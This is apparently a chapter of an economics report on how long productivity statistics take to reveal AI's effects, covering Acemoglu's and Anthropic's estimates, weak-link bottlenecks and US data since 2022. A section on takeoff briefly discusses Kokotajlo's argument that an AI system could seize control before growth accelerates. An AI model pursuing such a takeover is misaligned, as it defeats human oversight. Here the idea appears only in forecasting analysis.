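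Averaging over several years reduces the effect of chance. The standard error of an average over *n* years, or the typical distance between that average and the true trend, is 1.4 / √*n*. Economists often require a change to be at least two standard errors before they accept it. A rise of *d* points reaches that size when

*n* = (2 × 1.4 / *d*)²

A rise of 0.7 points therefore takes (2.8 / 0.7)² = 16 years to recognise, and a rise twice as large, 1.4 points, takes a quarter of that time, or four years.

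This assumes that the economist knows the old trend exactly, but in practice it is also an average of fluctuating years. If it comes from 20 years of data, its standard error is about 0.31 points, and recognising a new trend takes longer.

| Rise in trend growth, points | Years needed, old trend known exactly | Years needed, old trend estimated from 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 4 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 8 | 13 |
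| 0.7 | 16 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 31 | never |

"Never" applies because twice the error in the old trend alone is 0.63 points, more than the rise. Using a longer history would reduce that error only if the trend had been stable throughout, and the 1970s show it may not have been.

The calculation also shortens the wait by assuming that the data are correct, that the rise is sudden and lasting, and that its starting date is known. Economists who choose the starting date after looking at the figures will tend to pick the start of a run of years when growth was high by chance. Another assumption is that each year's fluctuation is independent of the last, whereas Goto and colleagues estimate that about 40 percent of a temporary deviation in the growth of output per hour carries over into the next year. If all fluctuations carried over at that rate, the waits would roughly double.

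After 16 years, there is still only a 50 percent chance of detecting a 0.7-point rise, because the measured rise will fall short of the true one about half the time. Raising the chance to 80 percent takes about 32 years. Lowering the threshold to one standard error shortens the wait from 16 years to four, but about one in six periods with no change in the trend would then appear to show a rise.

Suppose AI raised American trend growth by 0.7 points at the start of 2023. With everything else equal, the rise would reach two standard errors at the end of 2038. By the end of 2026, the updating rule would have raised the estimated trend by 0.27 points on average. But with yearly fluctuations of 1.4 points, the rule's estimate is typically off by about 0.35 points even when the trend does not change, so an economist could not yet tell a real effect from an ordinary run of good years.

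### Revisions against hindsight

Better data would help only if errors in the data were the main problem. Goto and colleagues tested this with a model that splits growth into a slow-moving trend, a temporary cycle and the errors in each published release. They fitted it to American data on TFP and output per hour, and calculated how the uncertainty about the trend in a given year shrinks as information arrives. The table shows the remaining uncertainty as a percentage of the uncertainty before any data for that year exist and before the workings of the model are known.

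| Information available | Output per hour | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| Data for earlier years only | 97 | 92 |
| First estimate for the year | 81 | 87 |
| All revisions to that estimate | 67 | 78 |
| Data for 12 years | 26 | 36 |

Revising the year's figure removes 14 percentage points of the uncertainty for output per hour and 9 points for TFP, with uncertainty measured as the variance (the square of the typical error). Data from later years remove more than 40 points for each. Faster and more accurate statistics would therefore help a little, but economists mostly have to wait for later data. After 12 years, the typical error is still half its original size for output per hour and 60 percent for TFP.

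Goto and colleagues also found that estimates made at the time showed changes in trend a few years late and sometimes showed changes that had not happened. Estimates of trend TFP growth made at the time fell around the recessions of 2001, 2008–09 and 2020, but those made with hindsight did not. An economist who mistook one of these dips for a lasting slowdown might then have mistaken the recovery for the effect of a new technology.

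Economists disagree about how quickly better methods can detect a change in trend, and Jacobs and van Norden describe both views. Luca Benati found in 2007 that even the best available techniques would probably have missed the slowdown of the 1970s while it was happening. In the same year, James Kahn and Robert Rich found that they could detect changes quickly by using several economic series at once. They reasoned that a lasting change in productivity growth should appear in all of them.

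Kahn and Rich's method detects a new trend quickly because it makes strong assumptions, including that all the series change trend at the same time and that trend growth is always either high or low. Jacobs and van Norden doubted these assumptions and pointed out that the method's assessment of a given date can change a good deal over the following few years.

### The odds of a high-growth period

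Models that allow only a high and a low rate of trend growth are useful because they give the probability that the trend is high, instead of a yes or no. Suppose output per hour grows 3 percent a year on average in the high state and 1.5 percent in the low state, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points in both. A year of 3 percent growth is then about 1.8 times as likely in the high state as in the low one. If someone starts with a 20 percent probability of the high state and growth is 3 percent every year, the probability rises to 31 percent after one year, 44 percent after two, 58 percent after three and 82 percent after five. A year of 2.25 percent growth, halfway between the two rates, would leave the probability unchanged.

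Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (San Francisco Fed, 2026) uses a more sophisticated model of this type, which also allows for the chance that the economy switches from one state to the other. By the end of 2025, the estimated probability that the United States was in a high-growth period was 57 percent based on output per hour and 21 percent based on utilisation-adjusted TFP, neither of which is strong evidence of a new era. The gap between the two figures probably reflects capital deepening from heavy investment in AI equipment.

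Abdelrahman and Foerster then asked how the surge of the 1990s would have looked at the time. With data up to 2025, their model clearly identifies the high-growth period from the mid-1990s because it also uses the strong growth that followed. They ran it again on data ending in 1997. The estimated probabilities of high growth based on output per hour and on TFP were both rising in 1996 and 1997, and the one based on output per hour was higher, as it is now. Neither was close to certainty, although the surge had begun about two years earlier. The rerun also used revised data, which makes the surge look clearer than it did at the time. The official figures of January 1997 showed no surge.

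They take the resemblance as a reason for cautious optimism about AI. The resemblance does show that a probability of 21 percent based on TFP cannot rule out a boom that has already begun. But they made the comparison for only one period, and chose one that ended in a boom. To know how reliably a rising probability signals a boom, economists would have to rerun the model at many past dates and count how often the probability rose in the same way but no boom followed. Goto and colleagues' false changes of trend suggest that they would find some such cases.

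## How much of an AI advance reaches the productivity figures

How long economists would have to wait to recognise an AI boom depends mostly on how much AI adds to trend growth. The earlier example assumed 0.7 points a year. Published estimates for the next decade run from less than 0.07 points of TFP growth a year to more than 1, and economists reach both ends of that range with the same formula. They disagree about which tasks AI can do, how many firms use it for them, how much it saves on each, and how much of the economy those tasks make up.

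### Hulten's theorem

Charles Hulten, who also worked on the auction prices of used machinery, showed in 1978 how to add up improvements in separate parts of an economy. Under Hulten's theorem, a small cost saving in one activity raises aggregate TFP as follows:

TFP gain = activity's share of GDP × proportional cost saving

Suppose an economy spends $5 of every $100 on bookkeeping, and new software cuts the cost by 20 percent. The same bookkeeping now costs $4, and the labour and machines that the other $1 paid for can make something else. TFP rises by 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 percent.

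Firms will also respond to the lower price, for example by buying more bookkeeping. If the saving is small, this adds almost nothing, because firms were already buying bookkeeping until another dollar of it was worth about a dollar. If the saving is large, the response matters, and the activity's share of GDP also changes. Much of the disagreement about AI comes from applying the formula to large savings.

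### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to AI. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, needed four numbers.

The first was the share of work that AI could affect. An earlier study had used GPT-4 to rate 19,265 tasks from an American catalogue of occupations. Acemoglu kept the tasks in which AI could affect more than half of the activities, weighted occupations by their total pay, and got 20 percent. He then needed the proportion of those tasks that firms could profitably hand to AI within ten years. His only estimate was 23 percent, from a study of image recognition, and he applied it to all the tasks. Multiplying 20 percent by 23 percent gives 4.6 percent of the economy.

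For the saving per task he averaged two experiments. In one, ChatGPT let people finish short writing jobs 40 percent faster. In the other, an AI assistant made customer service staff 14 percent faster. The average is 27 percent of labour costs. Labour accounts for 53.5 percent of costs in the industries concerned, so the overall saving is 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4 percent. The result is

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

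This means that TFP would be 0.66 percent higher after ten years, or less than 0.07 points of growth a year.

The total rose to 0.89 percent when he included an experiment in which programmers worked 56 percent faster, and to about 0.9 percent when he assumed that the cost of AI would fall quickly enough to make 30 percent of the exposed tasks profitable. It fell to 0.53 percent when he assumed that about a quarter of the tasks were hard for AI to learn, because they depend on context and have no clear measure of success, and that labour savings on them would be only 7 percent.

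The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are old. The experiments used tools built on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, far weaker than the models of 2026, and a figure for image recognition gives little information about software that writes and programs. If firms could profitably use AI for every exposed task and saved 80 percent of the labour on each, the formula would give 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.535 = 8.6 percent over ten years, or 13 times his estimate. Even then the gain would be below 0.9 percentage points a year, because four fifths of work would be unaffected.

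### Why other estimates are higher

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of Acemoglu's inputs and arrived at 0.7 points of TFP growth a year, as Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and so has an interest in the answer, produced a larger figure. In *Estimating productivity gains*, its researchers had Claude read 100,000 user conversations and estimate how long each task took with AI and how long it would have taken a professional without it. The typical estimated time saving was about 80 percent. Using Hulten's theorem and assuming that the whole economy adopts AI within ten years, they calculated that labour productivity would grow 1.8 points a year faster and TFP 1.1 points faster.

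Over ten years this is a TFP gain of 10.8 percent, about 16 times Acemoglu's. The next table breaks down the difference. The share of work affected in the right-hand column is a rough estimate from Anthropic's total, assuming savings of 80 percent on every task.

| Link in the chain | Acemoglu | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work affected | 4.6% | about 11% |
| Labour productivity gain on that work | 0.27 | 1.61 |
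| Labour's share | 0.535 | 0.6 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 10.8% |

The gain per task matters more than the share of work, because it differs by a factor of 6 and the share by only about 2.4. A factor of three comes from the data, since 80 percent is about three times 27 percent. The remaining factor of two comes from how Anthropic converted time saved into output. A worker who needs a fifth of the time can do five times as much of the task, and the formula counts the gain as the natural logarithm of 5, or 1.61. This assumes that people will do much more of a task when it becomes quicker. If they do only as much as before, 11 hours in every hundred shrink to about 2, and output per hour rises by about 10 percent over the decade instead of nearly 20.

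The estimated 80 percent time saving is also uncertain. Claude cannot observe the time people spend checking or correcting its work after a conversation ends. Anthropic notes that randomised trials have usually found smaller savings, of 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, and that one found none. The researchers also tested Claude's ability to estimate how long 1,000 completed software jobs had taken, given only a title and description of each. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. The test did not cover how long people take when they work with AI.

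A later report, Anthropic (2026), repeated the calculation with a million conversations and varied the assumptions. The elasticity of substitution in the table measures how readily people shift their effort towards a task that has become quicker. If it is below 1, the slow tasks limit the gain on the whole job, and if it is above 1, people specialise in the fast ones.

| Assumption | Points added to annual labour productivity growth |
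|---|---|
| Original method (elasticity of 1) | 1.8 |
| Savings reduced for tasks at which Claude fails | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Elasticity of 0.5 and allowance for failures | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Elasticity of 1.5 | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| Original method, counting rarely seen tasks | about 5 |

Even the most cautious row implies about 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points of TFP growth a year, several times Acemoglu's figure. The estimate is sensitive to which tasks are counted. In the last row, including tasks that appear as few as 15 times in a million conversations nearly triples it, although nobody has shown that AI saves time on such tasks across the economy.

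Whether aggregate statistics can detect AI's effect on productivity depends on which estimate of that effect is right. If the old trend were known exactly and a change had to exceed two standard errors to count as detected, a rise of 1.8 percentage points in the annual growth of output per hour would be detectable in two or three years. Acemoglu's figures imply about 0.1 percentage points a year of extra GDP growth, which would take nearly 800 years to detect.

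### What counts as adoption

Each of these calculations needs a share of firms that use AI, but the available adoption figures measure different things. Acemoglu cites an estimate that fewer than 1.5 percent of American businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and he expected small firms to remain slow to adopt it. Anthropic's researchers found that in 49 percent of occupations people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, up from 36 percent in an earlier count. An occupation counts even if only a few people have tried the tasks, so the 49 percent is evidence of how widely AI can be applied rather than of how many workers rely on it.

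Anthropic's researchers estimated how much of a working day Claude could complete successfully. Data entry clerks score high even though Claude covers only two of their nine tasks, because it does well at the one that fills most of their time. Microbiologists score lower than their task list suggests, because Claude can help with half of their tasks but not with the laboratory work that takes longest. Even this measure can overstate the effect, since a teacher who uses Claude to prepare a lecture still has to spend an hour delivering it.

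Success also depends on how people use the model. Claude succeeded on about 60 percent of tasks that would take a person less than an hour, and 45 percent of those that would take five hours or more, when other software sent it a single request. Its success rate fell much more slowly with task length in conversations, where users could correct it. These rates would probably be lower for tasks picked at random, because users choose which tasks to bring. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that experienced users attempt more valuable tasks and succeed more often, which suggests that people need practice with a model to get its full benefit.

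Among the trials that Acemoglu used, only the one in customer service took place inside a working business. The 14 percent gain in that trial is an average, and the least experienced staff gained most while the best fifth did not gain at all. A firm that surveyed its staff after adopting such a tool could accurately report a large benefit in one team and none in another.

### Weak links

Even full adoption of a very capable AI system can leave output almost unchanged if other tasks hold production back. Charles Jones of Stanford calls these tasks weak links. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

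Suppose an economy needs 100 hours of work to make 100 units of output, and 10 of those hours go to a task that AI can do. The amount of this task people want per unit of output doesn't increase. AI then doubles its speed at the task every year.

| Year | Speed at the task | Hours for 100 units | TFP growth, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100.0 | |
| 1 | 2 | 95.0 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 92.5 | 2.7 |
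| 3 | 8 | 91.3 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 90.6 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 32 | 90.3 | 0.3 |

Suppose a task starts at 10 percent of the economy and AI halves its cost every year. Capability improves at a constant rate, but its effect on TFP growth roughly halves each year because the task's share of the economy shrinks as it gets cheaper. Hulten's theorem still holds at each step, provided the calculation uses the task's current share. Multiplying the original 10 percent share by each year's 50 percent saving would wrongly predict 5 percent growth every year.

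Jones and Christopher Tonetti worked out the extreme case, in which AI becomes infinitely productive at some tasks. If those tasks make up a share *s* of GDP and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is *σ*, which is below 1, then

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − *s*))ᵐ, where *m* = *σ* / (1 − *σ*)

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, infinite software would raise GDP by about 2 percent. With 0.3, the preferred estimate, it would raise GDP by less than 1 percent. At that same elasticity of 0.3, an infinite supply of all the mental work a person could do on a computer, estimated at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by a little under 20 percent.

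That result depends heavily on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.3, infinite mental work would raise GDP by 50 percent, and with 0.75 it would more than triple it. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are about 0.4 to 0.5, but this differs from the elasticity between tasks. Estimates of either also describe the past, and firms get better at working around a bottleneck once it costs them a lot.

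The formula also holds the output of all other tasks fixed, as if the office workers whose jobs AI took over did no other work. If they moved into the remaining work and did it as well as the people already there, output would rise by a further 50 percent, so the total gain with an elasticity of 0.3 would be nearly 80 percent rather than 20. Retraining accountants as nurses or electricians would take years, so the lower figure is a better guide to the first years and the higher one to later decades.

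Jones and Tonetti then simulated the future with a model in which AI also speeds up research. If machines improve as fast as they have across American business since 1950, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than under constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. According to Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a revised version gives 13 percent for 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, believing that automation will happen sooner.

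Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of this disagreement to how seriously each side takes the bottlenecks. The historical evidence does not settle the disagreement. To measure how many tasks firms had automated, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to research each industry, a step they call "heroic". At their baseline elasticity, machines improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than workers did. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum drops to 0.1 points, leaving much less acceleration to project forward.

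### Capability that has no price

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by the length of the software tasks a model can complete at least half the time, measured by how long they take people. Anthropic gives METR's figures as 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model. This increase is not measured in dollars, and it affects GDP only if someone pays for the longer tasks or uses them to produce more.

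Scientific results can also add little to the national accounts. Jones and Tonetti mention AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein structure or mathematical proof that anyone can download free has no price, so it adds nothing to GDP directly. If mathematical research cost 0.01 percent of GDP and AI halved that cost, TFP would rise by 0.005 percent under Hulten's theorem.

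Gains inside AI companies are even harder to find in the productivity figures. Suppose AI doubles the research that a developer's staff and computers produce. Statisticians mostly value a company's in-house work by what it costs, so recorded research output would stay the same. The improvement would reach TFP only when customers bought the better models and produced more with them.

Acemoglu left scientific breakthroughs out of his estimate because he thought large ones were unlikely to matter within ten years. He may be right about TFP even if AI makes large discoveries sooner than he expected, since a discovery has to become a product that many firms use before it raises TFP. That took more than two decades for the microprocessor.

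### When old models spread

TFP can also rise even if AI capability does not improve, as firms adopt existing methods. Suppose developers stopped improving their models today, and existing systems could save 30 percent of labour costs on tasks that make up 20 percent of all pay. If labour's share of income is 0.6, full adoption would raise TFP by 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.6, or 3.6 percent. If adoption rose from 20 to 80 percent over six years, TFP would grow about 0.36 points a year faster over that period and then return to its old rate.

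Anthropic's estimate of 1.8 percentage points a year assumes that the models, and people's skill in using them, stay as they were when the researchers took their sample. All of the growth it projects therefore comes from adoption.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms hand a task to a machine as soon as it becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving. A firm that switches five years later gets five years of improvement at once. Slow adoption therefore delays growth, and TFP figures for the early 2030s could largely reflect the AI models of 2026. Those figures would not show whether better models existed that nobody had yet put to use.

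### Doubling times as a definition

People have often forecast AI's effects in terms of economic growth. In AI safety, "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from being useful to transforming the world. Paul Christiano's *Arguments about fast takeoff* defines a slow takeoff as one where the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Doubling in four years means growth of 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent for the world economy now. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks weaker systems will have transformed the world before very powerful ones exist.

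Growth of 19 percent could not be mistaken for an ordinary good year, so the difficulty of detecting a small change in trend hardly matters here. But the signal comes late. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, an online post, describes an economy with a small AI-driven part and everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.1 percent of output and quadruples every year, while the rest grows 3 percent a year.

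| Year | AI-driven output | Other output | Growth of the total, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 99.9 | |
| 1 | 0.4 | 102.9 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 106.0 | 4 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 109.2 | 7 |
| 4 | 25.6 | 112.4 | 19 |
| 5 | 102.4 | 115.8 | 58 |
| 6 | 409.6 | 119.3 | 142 |

The economy doubles between years 1 and 5 and again in year 6 alone, so this barely counts as a slow takeoff. The AI part grows at the same rate throughout, but the economy's total growth stays close to normal for two years and later rises from 7 percent to 58 percent within two years. Anyone waiting for the first doubling to confirm a slow takeoff would get that confirmation only after the fast growth had begun.

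Christiano's definition can also miss large advances in AI. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* raises the possibility that governments will keep AI out of fields such as housing and medicine. AI could then be extraordinarily capable for years without GDP growing quickly, and by Christiano's definition no takeoff would have happened. The researcher Ajeya Cotra avoids this problem by defining transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. Slow growth alone cannot show that AI falls short of her definition, but growth figures cannot show that AI meets it until people use the software.

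### Growth as a warning

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that people who worry about AI should care about the date after which they can no longer do much to reduce the danger, and that this date could come years before growth speeds up. Faster growth and a loss of control would both result from more capable AI, but through different abilities and after different delays, since an AI system has to defeat its opponents to seize control and reach millions of firms to raise GDP.

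Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output did not begin to grow much faster until the nineteenth century. The example shows that a large shift in power can come before faster growth, but not that this is likely with AI, and Kokotajlo calls his arguments inconclusive.

Weak links strengthen Kokotajlo's case, because they slow the benefits of AI without slowing the harm. Jones notes that damage to a single link can do great harm, as when someone uses an AI system that is superhuman at programming to attack the financial system. A hospital needs doctors, drugs, electricity and working computers to treat patients, but an attacker can stop treatment by disabling any one of them. Slow TFP growth is therefore poor evidence of whether AI is safe or dangerous, and Kokotajlo's argument gives no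 reason to expect a disaster in any particular year.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus tried to use growth figures to study the more distant future. He describes a singularity as a point at which growth accelerates without limit because information technology improves so fast. This can happen if information easily replaces other inputs. If it doesn't, the inputs that are hard to replace hold growth back.

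Nordhaus derived several signs that should appear in the data as a singularity approaches. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives two of them. Productivity growth should be rising, but it had been slowing. Capital owners' share of income should be heading for 100 percent. Jones and Tonetti put that share at 33 percent in 2000 and 42 percent in 2023. At that pace, it would reach 100 percent in about 150 years. One commenter on the forum counted five tests that failed and two that put the singularity more than a century away, and Nordhaus concluded that it was not near.

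His conclusion was reasonable for the trends he had, but it is weaker as a forecast because extrapolating past data cannot account for a technology that changes the trend. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations based on past business growth, three futures look almost the same for 75 years, and no test on data from those years could tell them apart. In one, people never automate the last 3 percent of tasks and growth eventually falls. In another, they automate everything and growth explodes. In the middle case, growth accelerates while capital's share stays near 37 percent, so the capital-share test would not detect the acceleration while it was happening.

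The tests are more useful for ruling out a singularity that is already under way. If machines everywhere improved as fast as computers have, the growth rate in Jones and Tonetti's model would pass 6 percent by 2030, and the productivity test would detect that within a few years. A report for the foundation Open Philanthropy reached a similar view of extrapolation in general, finding no good economic grounds for confidently forecasting 3 percent world growth until 2100. Such a forecast would rule out transformative AI this century.

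### Organisations as the limit

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly and call AI transformative. Unlike people who turn benchmark scores into growth forecasts, they expect changes in people and organisations to determine how quickly AI has its effects. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results someone can check and its performance on open-ended ones.

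Most of the evidence in this section fits their view. The gap they describe resembles Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks, and the J-curve gives a reason for a long delay. But growth would be slow whether organisations were holding AI back or AI was less useful than its scores suggest. Data on firms could separate the two explanations. If organisations are holding AI back, firms that reorganise around AI should gain much more than firms that buy the same systems and change nothing.

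Their argument is weakest for the AI companies themselves. The staff who use the models also build them, they can check the results of much of their work, and no outside customer or regulator has to approve changes to how they work. An AI company can therefore reorganise in weeks, while a hospital or a bank takes years. If AI speeds up AI research before it speeds up most other work, capability could accelerate for some time while slow reorganisation elsewhere kept productivity growth close to its old rate.

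## What lies behind faster US output per hour since 2022

Since about mid-2022, American output per hour has grown faster than it did in the 2010s. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and by early 2026 some economists were crediting AI with the gain. Others pointed to weak hiring, a burst of new businesses after the pandemic, or data centre construction. As in the 1970s, several possible causes changed at about the same time.

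### The figures and their starting dates

Syverson's figures for the Economic Innovation Group show growth in output per hour rising from 1.5 to about 2.2 percent a year, but after only four years the increase could still be chance. The Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports the figures the BLS released on 5 November. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, as output grew 3.7 percent and hours only 0.1 percent. The 2.1 percent rise from a year earlier is a better guide, because revisions often move a single quarter's figure by more than a point. In the same release, the BLS raised its second-quarter estimate from 1.4 to 2.1 percent.

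The table shows yearly growth in private business outside farming, in percent. It combines FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series for TFP with the matching FRED series for output per hour. (FRED is a database that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis runs, and these are BLS figures from March 2026.)

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 2.0 | −1.6 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
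| TFP | 3.9 | −1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Difference | −1.9 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The size of the pickup depends heavily on the starting year. Output per hour grew an average of 2.5 percent a year between 2022 and 2025, but only 1.5 percent a year between 2021 and 2025, the same as in the 2010s. Syverson thinks the rise and fall in productivity during the pandemic was mostly spurious, reflecting changes in utilisation and in which people were working. An average that starts before the pandemic avoids this problem. The BLS estimates growth of 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in 2007–19.

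This longer average also helps date the gain. If growth was about 2.2 percent a year both over the whole period and since mid-2022, it must also have been about 2.2 percent between the end of 2019 and mid-2022. That means output per hour was already nearly 2 percent above its old trend before ChatGPT came out, and it was nearly 5 percent above by late 2026. Generative AI cannot explain the first part of that gain.

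All these figures may change. In December 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) raised its estimate of 2024 TFP growth in private business from 1.3 to 1.5 percent, after finding slightly more output and fewer inputs. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) announced revisions to GDP back to the first quarter of 2021 and a plan to replace a consumer price index for software with one that includes games and hosting services. Syverson wrote before that update, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics published its average of 2.2 percent after it.

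### Two estimates of TFP

Syverson adds in a footnote that the pattern he describes also holds for TFP. Abdelrahman and Foerster at the San Francisco Fed found that TFP growth since 2022 had been relatively modest. Both statements can be true because there is more than one TFP series.

The official series supports Syverson. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), TFP grew 1.0 percent a year in 2019–25, up from 0.6 percent in 2007–19. That increase of 0.4 percentage points is a little more than half the increase in the growth rate of output per hour.

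Abdelrahman and Foerster used Fernald's series, which removes the estimated effect of utilisation. They measured growth from 2022, a low point from which even official TFP grew 1.3 percent a year, so the starting year cannot explain their modest result. The utilisation adjustment can, if people and machines worked harder after 2022. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the same argument more bluntly and concludes that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for either hours or utilisation.

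The adjustment is unreliable over periods this short. Utilisation would have had to rise by nearly 3 percent over the four years to account for all of the extra 0.7 points a year, and the fast growth would then continue only if utilisation kept rising.

### More capital for each hour of work

The gap between output per hour and TFP is mostly capital deepening. In 2024, output per hour rose 3.0 percent. TFP contributed 1.5 points, capital deepening 1.1, and changes in the age, education and sex of the workforce 0.3. In 2025 the rise was 2.2 percent, of which TFP contributed 0.8 points, capital deepening 0.9 and the workforce 0.4. (The parts do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

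The information industry, which includes software and data processing, is an example. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity and related data, 2024*, the industry's output grew 4.1 percent while its labour input fell 0.9 percent, so each unit of labour produced about 5 percent more. But the industry also used 6.5 percent more capital and 2.8 percent more purchased materials and services, so its TFP rose only 0.8 percent.

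Abdelrahman and Foerster think workers have been getting better tools, such as new software and more computing capacity, without the economy as a whole yet becoming more efficient. But capital input for the whole country grew 2.7 percent in 2025, about the same as in each of the previous four years and less than the 3.0 percent growth in 2019. Capital per hour grew faster mainly because hours almost stopped growing, falling 0.1 percent in 2024 and rising 0.4 percent in 2025.

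In 2007–19, capital grew about 2.4 percent a year and hours about 0.6 percent, so capital per hour grew 1.8 percent a year. In 2024–25, capital per hour grew about 2.55 percent a year. Slower growth in hours accounted for about 0.45 points of that increase and faster growth in capital for 0.3. Capital's share of income in these figures is about 0.39, so the faster growth in capital added only about 0.1 points a year to growth in output per hour.

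Growth by type of capital does not suggest a surge in AI equipment either, at least through 2024, the last year with detailed data. Equipment's contribution to the growth of capital input fell from 1.1 percentage points in 2019 to 0.5 in 2024. Information processing equipment contributed 0.3 points in 2024, and its contribution had fallen for two years. Software and research contributed more than half of the growth in capital, but their part had increased only slightly since 2019.

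These estimates could be too low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates the latest year's capital input from only six broad groups of assets, and its deflators may understate improvements in AI chips. Counting AI hardware more accurately could lower measured TFP growth. If capital really grew 3.7 percent in 2025, and all of the missing capital was imported, so that output was recorded correctly, capital deepening would have contributed about 1.3 points instead of 0.9, and TFP would have grown about 0.4 percent instead of 0.8.

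Capital deepening contributed slightly more than TFP to growth in output per hour in 2025, but less than it had in 2024, so it cannot be the source of a new acceleration. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, nevertheless takes the slowdown in TFP as a sign that capital spending, including on AI, produced the 2025 gains.

### New firms and weak hiring

Syverson notes that Americans started more businesses and changed jobs more often during the pandemic, at about the time productivity growth sped up. Both can raise output per hour, because new firms use newer methods and workers move to jobs that suit them better. This explanation fits the timing better than any other, and it could also account for the gain before mid-2022.

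The size of the effect is harder to judge. If one worker in ten moved to a job where an hour produces 10 percent more, output per hour would rise by 1 percent, or 0.25 points a year over four years. That is about a third of the acceleration, and a shift that large and successful would be unusual. The boost to growth also ends when workers stop moving to more productive jobs, and firms have hired little since 2024. New firms could prolong it if they keep growing for several years.

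Hiring stalled too late to explain the start of the pickup in productivity. Hours grew 5.5 percent in 2021, then more slowly for two years, and stopped growing in 2024. After 2023, slow growth in hours added about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth through capital deepening, on the calculation above.

Errors in counting hours would matter more. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* commentary warns that the employment benchmark data may leave out unauthorised immigrants who are still working. If that made recorded growth in hours 0.3 points a year too low, recorded growth would be 0.3 points too high for output per hour and about 0.2 points too high for TFP. Nobody has established the size of the error, and it could not explain the start of the pickup unless it began well before the recent changes in immigration.

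The BLS measure of labour's share of output fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share would fall if AI were replacing workers, but it would also fall if pay were slow to catch up with productivity growth from any source. Real hourly pay rose 1.0 percent over the year, about half as much as output per hour.

### Data centres

The data-centre boom came too late to have started the pickup in productivity growth. Private construction of data centres was running at about $11 billion a year in January 2022, less than 0.05 percent of GDP (Federal Reserve, 2026). Syverson writes that by 2025 AI investment was large enough to be clearly visible in the national figures.

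The spending also adds less to output than its size suggests, because most of it goes on imports. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to simulate what would have happened without the boom, and found that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. The effect was 0.6 percent when he included the accompanying rise in share prices, which led people to spend more.

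Economists at the Federal Reserve Board estimated that AI spending added about 0.73 points to annualised GDP growth of 2.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026, even though net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45 points, Axios reports. Because the 0.73 points is annualised, it amounts to about 0.18 percent of GDP in one quarter, more than half of Furman's estimate for the whole boom. The Fed economists' estimate also covers software and power infrastructure, and it adds up spending, whereas Furman's model allows for higher interest rates, which reduce other investment, such as housing.

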